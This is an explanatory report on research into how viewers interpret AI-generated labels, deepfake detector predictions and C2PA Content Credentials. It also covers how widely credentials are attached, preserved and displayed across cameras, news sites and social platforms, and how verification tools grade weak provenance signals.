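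Even in the best of these results, an unaided judgment is weak evidence. Chen and Goh's participants called 72% of the deepfakes and 21% of the real videos fake, so a verdict of "fake" has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. If 1% of videos are fake, that verdict raises the probability that a video is fake to only about 3%.

Detectors can sometimes supply information that viewers lack. Hashmi and colleagues report that detectors had scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the same videos where people scored 63%. But in *Is this real?*, people outperformed the detection algorithm on video, while on face images the algorithm did very well and people performed at chance.

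### Credentials in three states

The closest test of graded provenance is an early study, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023). In it, 595 people in the United States and Britain viewed a mock Twitter feed containing seven images and two videos. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it, such as that a photograph showed a meteor falling into a volcano. They then rated the same posts again with Content Credentials attached. Clicking an icon opened a panel that listed who had signed the record, when, and what edits they had made.

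About half of the participants saw only normal records, and the rest saw a mixture of normal, incomplete and invalid ones. A normal record had no gaps. An incomplete record had a gap because someone had edited the file without updating the record, for instance in a program that does not support the standard. An invalid record was one that someone had deliberately tampered with. The researchers did not explain these terms to participants because they wanted to reproduce a first encounter with the labels.

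The next table shows how average ratings changed once credentials appeared. A post counts as honest if its claim correctly described what the image or video showed.

| State of the record | Honest posts: trust | Honest posts: perceived accuracy | Deceptive posts: trust | Deceptive posts: perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, all records normal | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Normal, mixed feed | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
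| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

The rows cover different posts, so the posts themselves could explain part of the difference between rows. Comparing the same post across the two kinds of feed avoids this problem. Trust in one honest news article fell 0.48 points more with an incomplete record than with a normal one, and its perceived accuracy fell 0.43 points more. For another honest article, an invalid record produced extra drops of 1.13 points in trust and 1.16 points in perceived accuracy.

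In this small test, an incomplete record, the middle grade, worsened reactions to an honest article but did not detectably change reactions to a deceptive post. The deceptive post combined several pictures, and even its normal record showed this, so the word "incomplete" may have added little.

Feng and colleagues argue that an incomplete record alone should not change perceived accuracy, because harmless editing can make a record incomplete. An invalid record may justify some suspicion. Participants appear to have recognised that "invalid" was worse than "incomplete", but they treated both as evidence against the content.

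Feng and colleagues attribute this to participants confusing the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. The record covers how someone assembled a picture, so it can be flawless for a deceptive picture and broken for a truthful one. Participants rated their understanding of the display at 4.1 out of 5 on average, but one participant could not tell whether "invalid" meant that the item had failed a check or that the check itself had gone wrong. Several wanted a green, amber and red code for trustworthiness. The researchers advise against this and suggest that early versions could leave out colour altogether, because viewers would read it as a judgment on the picture.

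The details in the record were more useful than its state. The perceived accuracy of deceptive composite images fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points, which brought participants' judgments closer to the truth. However, each feed contained only two such images, and a harmless addition such as a logo might arouse the same suspicion.

The experiment shows that people can misread an intermediate grade, but it doesn't show that a binary display would work better, because all participants with a mixed feed saw all three states and nobody saw a version that merged "incomplete" with either of the others. The states also describe the condition of a record rather than the strength of the evidence that AI made something. Later, larger experiments have focused on AI labels, which are usually binary.

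### AI labels and the truth of a claim

An AI label describes how an image was made, but viewers may take it as a judgment on the accompanying story. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026, first released in 2025). Each participant saw 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI or human-made image.

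One group saw no labels. A second saw the words "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the last group, one in three images was mislabelled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had the AI label. Participants said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were. The next table compares each group that saw labels with the group that saw none.

| Image | Claim | Change when the feed contained labels |
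|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More people correctly rejected it |
| AI-generated | True | More people wrongly rejected it |
| Human-made | False | More people wrongly believed it |
| Human-made | True | No detectable change |

The intended benefit was small. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The side effects slightly outweighed it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured how well people separated true claims from false ones with

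d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true claims that a person believed, F is the share of false claims that they believed, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A value of 0 means no ability to tell them apart. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For an unbiased person who sees equal numbers of true and false claims, this is a fall from about 59% to 58% correct, so labels did little overall harm but certainly did not help.

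In the experiment, the label was useless as evidence about the claim because exactly half of the AI images accompanied true stories. On a real platform, where news organisations rarely illustrate reports with realistic AI images, a label might be a fair reason to doubt the story. The experiment shows that people judge stories by their image labels, but how often this misleads them depends on how often true stories carry AI images.

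People kept relying on labels even when some were wrong. In the mislabelling group, participants caught fewer false claims with AI images and believed more true ones, as expected if they judged partly by whether a label was present. For human-made images the difference was too small to detect, possibly because each person saw few mislabelled ones. Labels had no measurable effect on confidence in either group.

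Participants suspected that the labels were fallible. Even in the group where every label was correct, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought some human-made images were labelled. The wording of the questions may have encouraged these answers. A viewer who vaguely doubts a labelling system still doesn't know which labels to distrust, and a calibrated grade could add that information.

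Labels on text have had mixed effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested an article on a probability sample of British adults and found that an AI label lowered its perceived accuracy but had few broader consequences. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages shifted readers' views by 9.7 percentage points on average. About 95% of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

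A label can move judgments in the wrong direction. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang studied AI disclosure on science texts with 433 readers. The label made true information less credible and false claims more credible, according to the press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026). Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the opposite for false claims with images, so a result from one medium may not hold in another.

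### Content without a label

Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled content. Viewers who expect a platform to mark AI images may assume that an unmarked image has been checked and is genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Participants saw 12 posts, six with authentic photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether each event had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label, which read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

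The labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Unlabelled images gained 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. Among unlabelled images, the gain was statistically significant for authentic photographs but not for AI images. However, the difference between those two gains could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that unlabelled AI images are unaffected.

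When some AI images are labelled, viewers should be somewhat more confident that an unlabelled image is authentic. Three of the six AI images were labelled, so six of the nine unlabelled images were authentic. A viewer who knew this but couldn't tell the images apart should have raised the probability that an unlabelled image was authentic from 50% to 67%. Participants, who did not know how many AI images were labelled, raised their ratings by only about 2 points on a scale of 100. If labels covered just 10% of AI images, the correct increase would be about 3 points. The increase is unjustified when viewers assume that labels cover more AI images than they do, or when they treat a missing AI label as evidence that a caption is true, as some of Höltervennhoff's participants seem to have done.

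*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which unlabelled items gained credibility even after researchers explained the labelling policy, so explanation alone may not be enough. Another remedy is to label checked items as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Pennycook and others on news headlines, in which adding a "Verified" label removed the unearned gain in credibility for headlines with no label. The added label creates a three-state system in which viewers can recognise unmarked items as unchecked. This suggests that separating "checked and found genuine" from "not checked" could help with provenance too, although fact-checkers' verdicts concern truth, which provenance tools cannot establish.

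The wording of labels has a less consistent effect. In the German experiment, "Misleading" reduced perceived authenticity no more than "AI-generated" did, perhaps because the small print under both mentioned AI. Pawelczyk and colleagues contrast this with an American experiment by Wittenberg and others, in which "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "AI-generated" by 0.14. A scale of phrases can convey degrees of uncertainty only if viewers notice differences in wording, and these two studies don't establish whether they do.

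### A detector's prediction as advice

In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh and colleagues showed people graded output from a deepfake detector. Their two online studies had 15,016 participants. People and the leading detector of the time were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. People who saw the detector's prediction were more accurate than either people or the detector alone, but wrong predictions often made their answers worse.

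*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which reanalysed the data from Groh's study, describes the procedure. Participants watched a video and stated from 0% to 100% how likely it was to be a deepfake. They then saw the detector's graded prediction and gave a final answer on the same scale. The study did not test whether an ungraded verdict of "fake" would have worked as well. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) notes that all 304 people in a paid sample received the algorithm's answer, with no control group. The videos and the detector are also several generations old.

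More recent work suggests that people make poor use of such advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets, including Groh's, covering over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and judging headlines. People who initially disagreed with a correct AI answer switched to it only 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They usually resisted bad advice, largely because they tended to resist advice in general.

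Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, and that a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settle any disagreement. This method was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong, so the method did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A provenance detector may be right less often on material designed to fool it.

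This procedure makes the format of the result less important for a moderation team, because the software needs only a yes or no and reviewers never see the result. But it also requires a second reviewer in 22% to 49% of cases, which an ordinary viewer doesn't have. The datasets don't show which format is best for people who do see the result, because the tasks and participants differed as well as the format. Some datasets presented only a choice, some a choice with a confidence level, and some a probability.

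A high score may not persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who received advice from a lie-detection model that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves, because they reversed many of its correct verdicts. Detecting lies is a different task from detecting fabricated media, but labeling a recording as fabricated also implicitly accuses someone of deception.

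### Describing how AI was used

A label could describe what AI did to an image instead of grading the evidence that AI was involved. The two can vary independently, since there can be strong evidence that AI made a trivial edit or weak evidence that it generated an entire scene. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) presents a prototype social media feed from the MIT Media Lab that attempts to describe AI's role. Creators state which AI techniques they used and why, can attach source images and prompts, and mark the altered regions. Viewers can inspect this record, blur the generated regions and look up how openly the creator has disclosed AI use before. An automated detector checks the creator's disclosures.

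Fifteen creators each uploaded three posts with AI-generated or AI-edited images of the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers each assessed nine posts with varying amounts of disclosure. Creators said the system helped them explain their production decisions. Viewers used the descriptions and disclosure histories to judge trustworthiness, and said they became more aware of images that AI had only partly edited. They sometimes approved of a disclosure without trusting what the picture showed, a distinction that many participants in Feng's experiment had missed. They also questioned the detector's reliability.

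This is useful feedback on a prototype, but 15 viewers are too few to show much about the public. If about half of them misread a description, the share of the public who would misread it could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Even if none did, it could be as high as 18%. The study had no comparison group that saw an ordinary AI label, and much of the evidence is participants' own accounts of what they understood. Viewers who examine nine posts for a researcher will also read more carefully than people scrolling through a feed.

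Descriptions also depend on creators being honest and willing to provide them. In interviews before the main study, one creator worried that an AI label on a minor edit would make viewers assume that AI had produced the whole post. Another regarded prompts as private creative work. LeeYouk also cites a study in which detailed disclosures led news readers to check sources more but lowered trust and subscriptions, although readers said they preferred the detail.

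### The missing comparison

None of these experiments randomly assigned viewers to see either a binary or a graded version of the same provenance result, and no published experiment on AI labels appears to have done so. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for research on how judgments change when a label includes its risk of error. LeeYouk also lists uncertainty in detection as a subject for future work.

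A direct test would run one detector on a set of images or videos and show its results to randomly chosen groups in different formats. One group would see no result, another "detected" or "not detected", another a short verbal scale, and another a number with its reference class. The binary format would need at least two groups with different thresholds, because a single badly chosen threshold could make the graded formats look better than they are, and a well-chosen one could make them look worse.

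The items would have to include weak hits, false alarms and genuine photographs that have lost their credentials, because a strong and correct result is easy to present in any format. Participants should rate separately how likely it is that AI made the item and how likely it is that the accompanying claim is true. If they answer both before and after seeing the result, researchers can compare the likelihood ratio implied by each person's change in judgment with the result's actual likelihood ratio.

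Experiments could score the accuracy of participants' beliefs with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, with 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine item. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* used this score on Groh's data. Someone who answers 80% scores 0.04 if the item is fake and 0.64 if it is genuine, so unjustified certainty is heavily penalized. Participants should also make a decision, such as whether to publish a picture, with penalties that differ between groups, because graded signals should help most when users have different stakes.

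Such a study would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two formats takes about 1,600 people per group if each gives one rating. That difference is nearly twice the gain for unlabelled images in the German experiment. Collecting several ratings per person would reduce the number of people needed, but realistic base rates would increase it, because if 5% of items were fake, someone who judged 20 of them would see only one fake on average.

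## How widely Content Credentials are attached, preserved and shown

In the experiment with a mock Twitter feed, participants saw credentials because the researchers had put them there. Outside the laboratory, a viewer sees one only if a camera or program attached a manifest and the platform then read it and chose to display the result. Credentials can be lost as a picture travels to the viewer. For example, a press photographer may take a picture, edit it and send it to a newspaper, and a reader may then post it on a social network, where someone else sees it on a phone.

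### Signing at the camera

A camera that follows the C2PA standard writes the first manifest when it takes the picture. According to the C2PA specification, this manifest includes details of the camera, a thumbnail of the picture and hashes of the file. Many pictures never get a manifest because the camera does not support the standard or the photographer has not turned the feature on.

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon, Sony and Fujifilm had also added some support by 2025, when the photography news site PetaPixel spent two weeks testing a browser extension that displays any credentials on a web page. Its article *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* called the extension mostly useless because practically no photographs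 online had credentials to display. This was the site's impression, as it published no count. It blamed a standoff in which camera makers and news publishers were each waiting for the other to adopt the system. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures with AI edits, so ordinary photographs had none.

More devices now sign pictures. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, points to Google's Pixel 10 phone and Sony's PXW-Z300 professional video camera. According to the group's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the Pixel has brought provenance to millions of people. That claim covers how many people could sign a photograph, but not how many signed photographs anyone sees.

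In September 2026 Apple introduced its own system, Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The camera's sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and Apple's servers turn that data into a reference picture that viewers can compare with a later version. Two timestamps show the earliest and latest times the phone could have taken the picture. Apple (2026) argues that systems based on C2PA sign too late, after software that an attacker might control has processed the picture, and that viewers cannot detect a failure in the editing chain. Apple is promoting a rival product, but the first criticism describes a real difference in design. Viewers now have a second kind of record to look for, which only two phone models can produce.

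### Members, certified products and security levels

Membership figures make the standard look much more widespread than product figures do. The CAI has more than 6,000 members, but joining does not require a company to ship anything. A summary on the news page of C2PA (2026) presents a figure of that size as the number of members and affiliates with "live applications" of Content Credentials. The full announcement from C2PA (2026) says more vaguely that thousands of companies and organisations "implement and contribute to" the standard.

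C2PA launched a conformance programme in June 2025 to check whether products implement the standard correctly. The programme covers products that create credentials, products that check them, and the authorities that issue signing certificates. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Anyone can search the certified products in a public registry, the Conformance Explorer. The count of 54 leaves out uncertified software, which companies can also use to attach manifests.

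C2PA describes a place on the list as "an independent signal" that a product works as it should, but how independent it is depends on who checks the product. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes from a presentation by Scott Perry shortly before the launch, explains that companies would assess themselves in the first phase because auditing was complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Applicants also sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documentation, and answer questions from the programme's staff, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. This process involves more scrutiny than self-assessment alone but less than an outside audit.

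The programme also currently defines two security levels for signing certificates. Each certificate has its own level, so one copy of a product may have a lower level than the highest its design allows. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. A manifest can therefore already contain a graded signal about its signer, but whether a viewer sees it depends on the checking tool.

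C2PA revises the technical specification separately from these levels. Version 2.3, announced in February 2026, added support for live video and plain text files and made editing histories more specific. By July the current version was 2.4. Because revisions are frequent, a platform that can read one company's manifests may fail to read another's.

### A valid signature from a flawed camera

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera through a software update in August 2025. It then emerged that a flaw in the camera's software allowed a picture containing inauthentic material to receive a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates, as the encyclopedia entry *Content Credentials* records, and suspended the service, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (2026).

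The cryptography had worked, and each such file was exactly what the camera had signed. A valid signature is evidence that the camera photographed everything in the picture, but the strength of that evidence depends on the device's security, which is a matter of degree and can change after the picture is taken.

Suppose 1 in 100 genuine photographs and 1 in 10,000 fakes reach the viewer with a valid credential. The credential then has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the picture being genuine. If a flaw raises the share of signed fakes to 1 in 1,000, the ratio falls to 10, but a tool that reports only "valid" shows the same result in both cases. For any given share of signed fakes, a credential is weaker evidence when fewer genuine photographs carry one.

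An early version of the C2PA specification allowed software to keep validating a picture's manifest indefinitely, even if the signer's certificate later expired or was revoked. This rule protects archives, since a newspaper's photographs should not become suspect because a certificate has expired. But it is risky if the camera was already flawed when it signed. A report that the certificate "was valid at the time of signing and later revoked" would give an editor more information than "valid" or "invalid".

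A passing check also covers less than people may assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis, notes that the hash in a manifest skips an "exclusion range", a part of the file that someone can alter without failing the check. It argues that a provenance system should detect a change to any bit of the file, including metadata outside the C2PA record. It also says some of the standard's advocates overstate what the technology delivers.

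### Editing programs and AI generators

The photographer now crops the picture and brightens the sky. An editing program that supports the standard, such as those in Adobe's Creative Cloud, can add these changes to the history and sign the new version. A program that does not support it may discard the manifest when it saves the file. The standard's designers accepted this weakness, and its C2PA security document says that the system aims to prevent unauthorised tampering but does not protect against complete removal of the manifest. A forger who wants to hide an edit therefore has little reason to attack the cryptography instead of removing the manifest, which a careless photographer can also do by accident.

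The company that runs an AI image generator can sign every file by default. OpenAI and Google attach C2PA manifests. Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, but its Meta AI tool records AI origin in ordinary photo metadata. Credentials can be lost as soon as a file is downloaded. In a quick test of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, a writer for The Decoder found that the site's download button preserved the credentials, while the browser's "Save as" command saved a copy without them.

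### What reaches the readers of news sites

When the newspaper publishes the photograph, its website makes smaller copies, and a content delivery network (a company that stores copies of web pages close to readers) may compress them again. Either step can remove the manifest. The best measurement of what remains comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry.

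IPTC's software visits a list of news sites once a month, takes up to 20 recent articles from each and examines each article's lead image. On 1 November 2026 it reached 477 of the 554 sites on its list and analysed 7,350 images. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that 0.54% of the images, or about 40, had a C2PA manifest. The share was 0.22% in July, but with numbers this small, a change at a few publishers could account for the rise. The 0.54% figure may also overstate how common manifests are among all images on news sites, because lead images are more likely than others on a page to come from an agency with their metadata intact.

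IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) gives a breakdown of the July images. There were 15 with manifests among 6,845:

| Signer | Images |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 |
| IPTC | 4 |
| Adobe | 3 |
| Canva | 2 |

No camera maker had signed any of the 15 files, and four of them came from IPTC's website. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one file had changed after signing, as happens when a delivery network recompresses an image. An AI developer had signed more of the files than any other company. A reader who took any credential as a sign of an authentic photograph would therefore have been wrong about at least six of the 15.

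The crawl covers only published files, so it cannot show whether a missing manifest was stripped or never existed. Ordinary metadata gives some indication of how often stripping happens. Photo agencies have long embedded captions and credits, yet 89.3% of the images in the September crawl had no embedded metadata of any kind, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026). If publishing systems stripped manifests as often as that figure suggests they strip captions, only about one news picture in ten would reach readers with its credentials, even if every camera signed its pictures. The true share could be higher, since some of those images may never have had metadata.

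Publishers can fix missing image metadata. None of *USA Today*'s images included credit information in 2019, but 95% of its lead images did in 2026. The *Washington Post*'s share fell from 31% to zero over the same period. Across the first four crawls of 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and 18 went from some to none.

Some broadcasters sign their output systematically. IPTC (2026) reports that France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism, and that a Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year. The British government has announced a trial (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*, 2026). IPTC's crawl examines only still images, so it would miss signed video. These projects show that a newsroom can sign material every day, but not what share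 of the news people see is signed.

### Upload and display on social platforms

A reader now posts the photograph on a social network. The platform usually re-encodes the file to save space, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that most upload paths strip the manifest. But a platform can read the manifest first and show viewers the record or a simple AI label, or it can use the information internally and show them nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data without always displaying it.

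The two largest audits so far counted labels on AI-generated posts. For the first, published in October 2025, Indicator's staff made 516 posts on five platforms over three weeks, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). The second, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. The next table combines Indicator's reported rates with IPTC's (2026) analysis of which companies' material each platform recognised.

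| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | Whose material it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, none from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | None from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some from Meta |

LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for first place, but they missed different kinds of provenance data. LinkedIn apparently reads C2PA manifests but ignores the ordinary metadata that Meta uses. Pinterest checks both, but could not interpret the more complex manifests that Google produces under a different version of the specification. Instagram appears to read the ordinary metadata and ignore C2PA. An unlabelled picture on LinkedIn could therefore easily have come from Meta AI, and one on Pinterest from Google, but neither platform tells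 viewers this on screen.

If platforms never mislabelled genuine pictures, a missing label would reduce the odds that a picture is AI-generated to about a third of their earlier value on LinkedIn, but only to about 86% on Instagram. These figures apply only to a mix of AI material like the one Indicator posted. Content from a generator that adds no mark would go unlabelled far more often. The published results give no rate for genuine photographs wrongly labelled as AI, so readers cannot tell from them how strongly a visible label indicates AI origin.

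The audits tested whether platforms label AI content, not whether a press photograph signed by the camera keeps its manifest after upload or whether viewers can open that manifest. No published audit appears to have measured how often either happens. According to the AI Incident Database, the *Washington Post* ran a smaller test of AI labeling by posting an AI video on eight platforms. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which was hidden in the description.

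In July 2026, TikTok moved from general membership of C2PA to its steering committee, where it will help guide technical development. C2PA (2026) said at the time that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators applied themselves, so it can't be used to work out how many manifests TikTok received. Calculating the share of AI items that TikTok labels would also require the number it failed to label. In Indicator's test, TikTok labelled about a third.

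C2PA addresses stripping with "durable" credentials, which use both a watermark and a fingerprint to find a stored copy of the manifest. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts, reports that experiments have recovered credentials from printed copies. Someone still has to run the search, and C2PA acknowledges that people can defeat watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable. A recovered credential is therefore a graded result, even when the signature on the stored manifest is valid.

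### People who have no credentials to show

If a bystander with a five-year-old phone had taken the photograph instead of a press photographer, the bystander probably could not have signed it at capture, and careful handling later cannot supply what the phone did not record. The phones that sign every stage of a capture most securely are recent models, so the people least able to produce a credential include witnesses who cannot afford a recent phone or did not expect to need one.

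Others have the technology but also have good reasons to avoid it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She then films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. The footage's manifest could identify her, but removing it would make the footage look less trustworthy. The standard allows a signer to be anonymous or use a pseudonym, but a source in danger has to know how the software is configured. Apple designed its reference images so that outsiders cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone.

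Official advice on missing credentials conflicts. In its deployment guidance, C2PA tells organisations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". The NSA and its partners say a lack of provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy, but warn that widespread adoption could lead the public to suspect unsigned material anyway. The World Privacy Forum likewise notes that missing C2PA data can itself count against an item.

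Current coverage supports the NSA's position. Under the missing-credential formula, if 0.54% of genuine photographs arrive with a manifest and no fakes do, a missing manifest multiplies the odds of fabrication by 1.005, raising a 1% chance to 1.005%. Even this overstates the effect, because the 0.54% includes AI-generated images. In July, at most nine of the 6,845 images had a manifest from a signer other than OpenAI, which lowers the factor to about 1.001. For a missing credential to double the odds, half of all genuine photographs would have to reach viewers with one, more than 90 times the share of news images that had a manifest in November.

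A missing signature is informative only when the publisher signs everything and the copy comes directly from that publisher. If a clip on a social network is presented as part of a France Télévisions bulletin but has no signature, it may be fake, or the platform may have removed the signature. The missing signature is little help in deciding which, but anyone can compare the clip with the original, because the broadcaster keeps its signed bulletins on a page of its website.

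## What verification tools and platforms tell their users

Even when a watermark or manifest reaches a viewer intact, the company that runs the checking tool must choose what to show. The Microsoft report by Young and colleagues examines that choice in unusual detail. It considers an AI-generated file that a company has signed online and protected with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Databases link the watermark and the fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest. The report then lists what a checking tool could find after ordinary handling, software errors or an attack.

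### Sixty combinations and five results

The manifest check can end in three ways. The file has a manifest whose hash matches it, has one whose hash does not match, or has none. The watermark check can end in five ways. The watermark may lead to a stored manifest that matches the file, to one that does not match, or to a record missing from the database. The tool may also find no watermark, or fail to run the check at all. The fingerprint check has five similar endings. Multiplying these gives 75 combinations, of which the report lists 60, sorted into five results:

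| Result | Meaning | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media validates | The attached manifest is valid and matches the file | 16 | High |
| Match | The attached manifest is missing or does not match, but the watermark leads to a stored one that does | 4 | High |
| Possible match | Only the fingerprint leads to a matching stored manifest, so a person should review it | 8 | Low or lowest |
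| Media modified | The file has changed since signing, so the tool cannot say who produced it | 10 | Low or lowest |
| Indeterminate | The tool cannot determine where the file came from | 22 | Low, lowest or none |

These names come from an appendix. The main text calls three of the results "invalid", "presentation may validate" and "presentation matches", so the wording varied even within one report.

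The 20 high-confidence combinations reduce to two situations. In the first, the attached manifest passes every check. The watermark and fingerprint results then make no difference, so 16 combinations share one result. In the second, the attached manifest is missing or no longer matches the file, but the watermark contains an identifier that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

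High confidence means only that the file and the signer's statements about it are unaltered. Microsoft would vouch for the truth of those statements only if it had generated and signed the file online. If someone signs a fake with a stolen certificate and nobody has reported the theft, the tool may display a false record of a camera capture with high confidence.

A low-confidence result is also specific to a particular claim. Suppose a tool detects the watermark in an AI-generated picture, but the hashes do not match because a social network compressed the file. Young and colleagues class this as a low-confidence result and advise against showing it to users who might trust it too much. The tool has little basis for calling the file an exact copy, but it may have strong evidence that an AI system made the picture. Young and colleagues accept in their report's appendix that the best watermarks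 can reliably indicate that content is AI-generated. Google's and OpenAI's public checkers report such watermark detections.

Some of the grading also depends on judgment. All eight "possible matches" involve a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, and an exact match should mean the same thing whether a watermark or a fingerprint led to it. In some of the eight, the watermark points to a different record, which justifies caution. In others, the watermark check could not run, and the report does not fully explain why those deserve the lowest confidence.

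A third of the combinations justify high confidence, but Young and colleagues expect most files to have nothing to validate, the worst outcome, until credentials are more common. Only about one news image in 200 carries a manifest, so a tool that displays only high-confidence results will show nothing for nearly all news images.

### Microsoft's reasons for showing the public less

Young and colleagues ask toolmakers to consider reserving the weaker signals for forensic investigators. Social platforms and public checkers would show validated manifests by default. A company that chose to show weaker results would have to distinguish them clearly from the strong ones.

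Their main reason is that attackers can exploit people's trust in a doubtful result. They describe "reversal" attacks, which make a genuine item look synthetic or a synthetic one look genuine. A forger who cannot break a signature may still be able to plant a watermark or alter a picture until its fingerprint matches something else. Planting weak signals achieves less if the public never sees them. Investigators are less likely to rely too much on a weak signal because they can treat it as one clue among several.

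The report finds a related problem with AI detectors. People trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more damage. A fake that passes a detector with an excellent record will be more convincing than one that passes a poor detector. The same argument applies to any high-confidence result, including those Microsoft would display.

Security is another reason to restrict access, because someone who can query a watermark detector without limit can learn how to remove or forge the mark. The report therefore recommends safeguards such as several watermarks or separate keys before a company opens a detector to everyone. Google allows roughly ten image checks a day in its Gemini app, and OpenAI limits the rate of requests to its checking service.

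Young and colleagues base this engineering analysis on lists of possible attacks and mock-ups of displays, and they leave in-depth studies of users and alternative designs to later work. They call for research on how people react to a mixture of items with and without credentials, and on how to show the difference between strong and weak signals. The experiment with a mock Twitter feed gives their case some support, because viewers judged an honest article less favorably when its record was incomplete. But it did not test whether hiding that record would have improved their judgments.

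### The case for showing weak signals

A blank result also influences people. Take the earlier two-grade detector, which gives strong hits on 70% of marked items and weak hits on another 20%. If its public version displays only strong hits, a weak hit looks the same as no hit. Suppose half of the items carry the mark. A viewer who reasons correctly from a blank result will put the probability of a mark at 23%, but the company knows that the correct figure for an item with a weak hit is 96%.

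Young and colleagues concede part of this objection. They expect people to grow suspicious of anything without credentials as credentials spread, and suggest that tools might then display "provenance cannot be asserted" instead of nothing. Viewers could take a blank space for a failed check, so a message that the tool could not reach a conclusion might better protect a bystander's unsigned footage of an atrocity.

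They also cite the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, run by the human rights group WITNESS, as a setting where weak signals are useful. Journalists and civil society groups there treat a tool's output as one part of a longer investigation. It is difficult to decide who counts as an investigator. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's text watermark detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, among others. The list does not mention human rights groups outside Europe. OpenAI reserves its text detector for research and academic institutions that study subjects such as detection reliability, and currently excludes other uses, which would seem to rule out a newsroom that only wants to check a document. Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated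 images* describes an AI detector, also in private preview, for pictures from Google and other companies.

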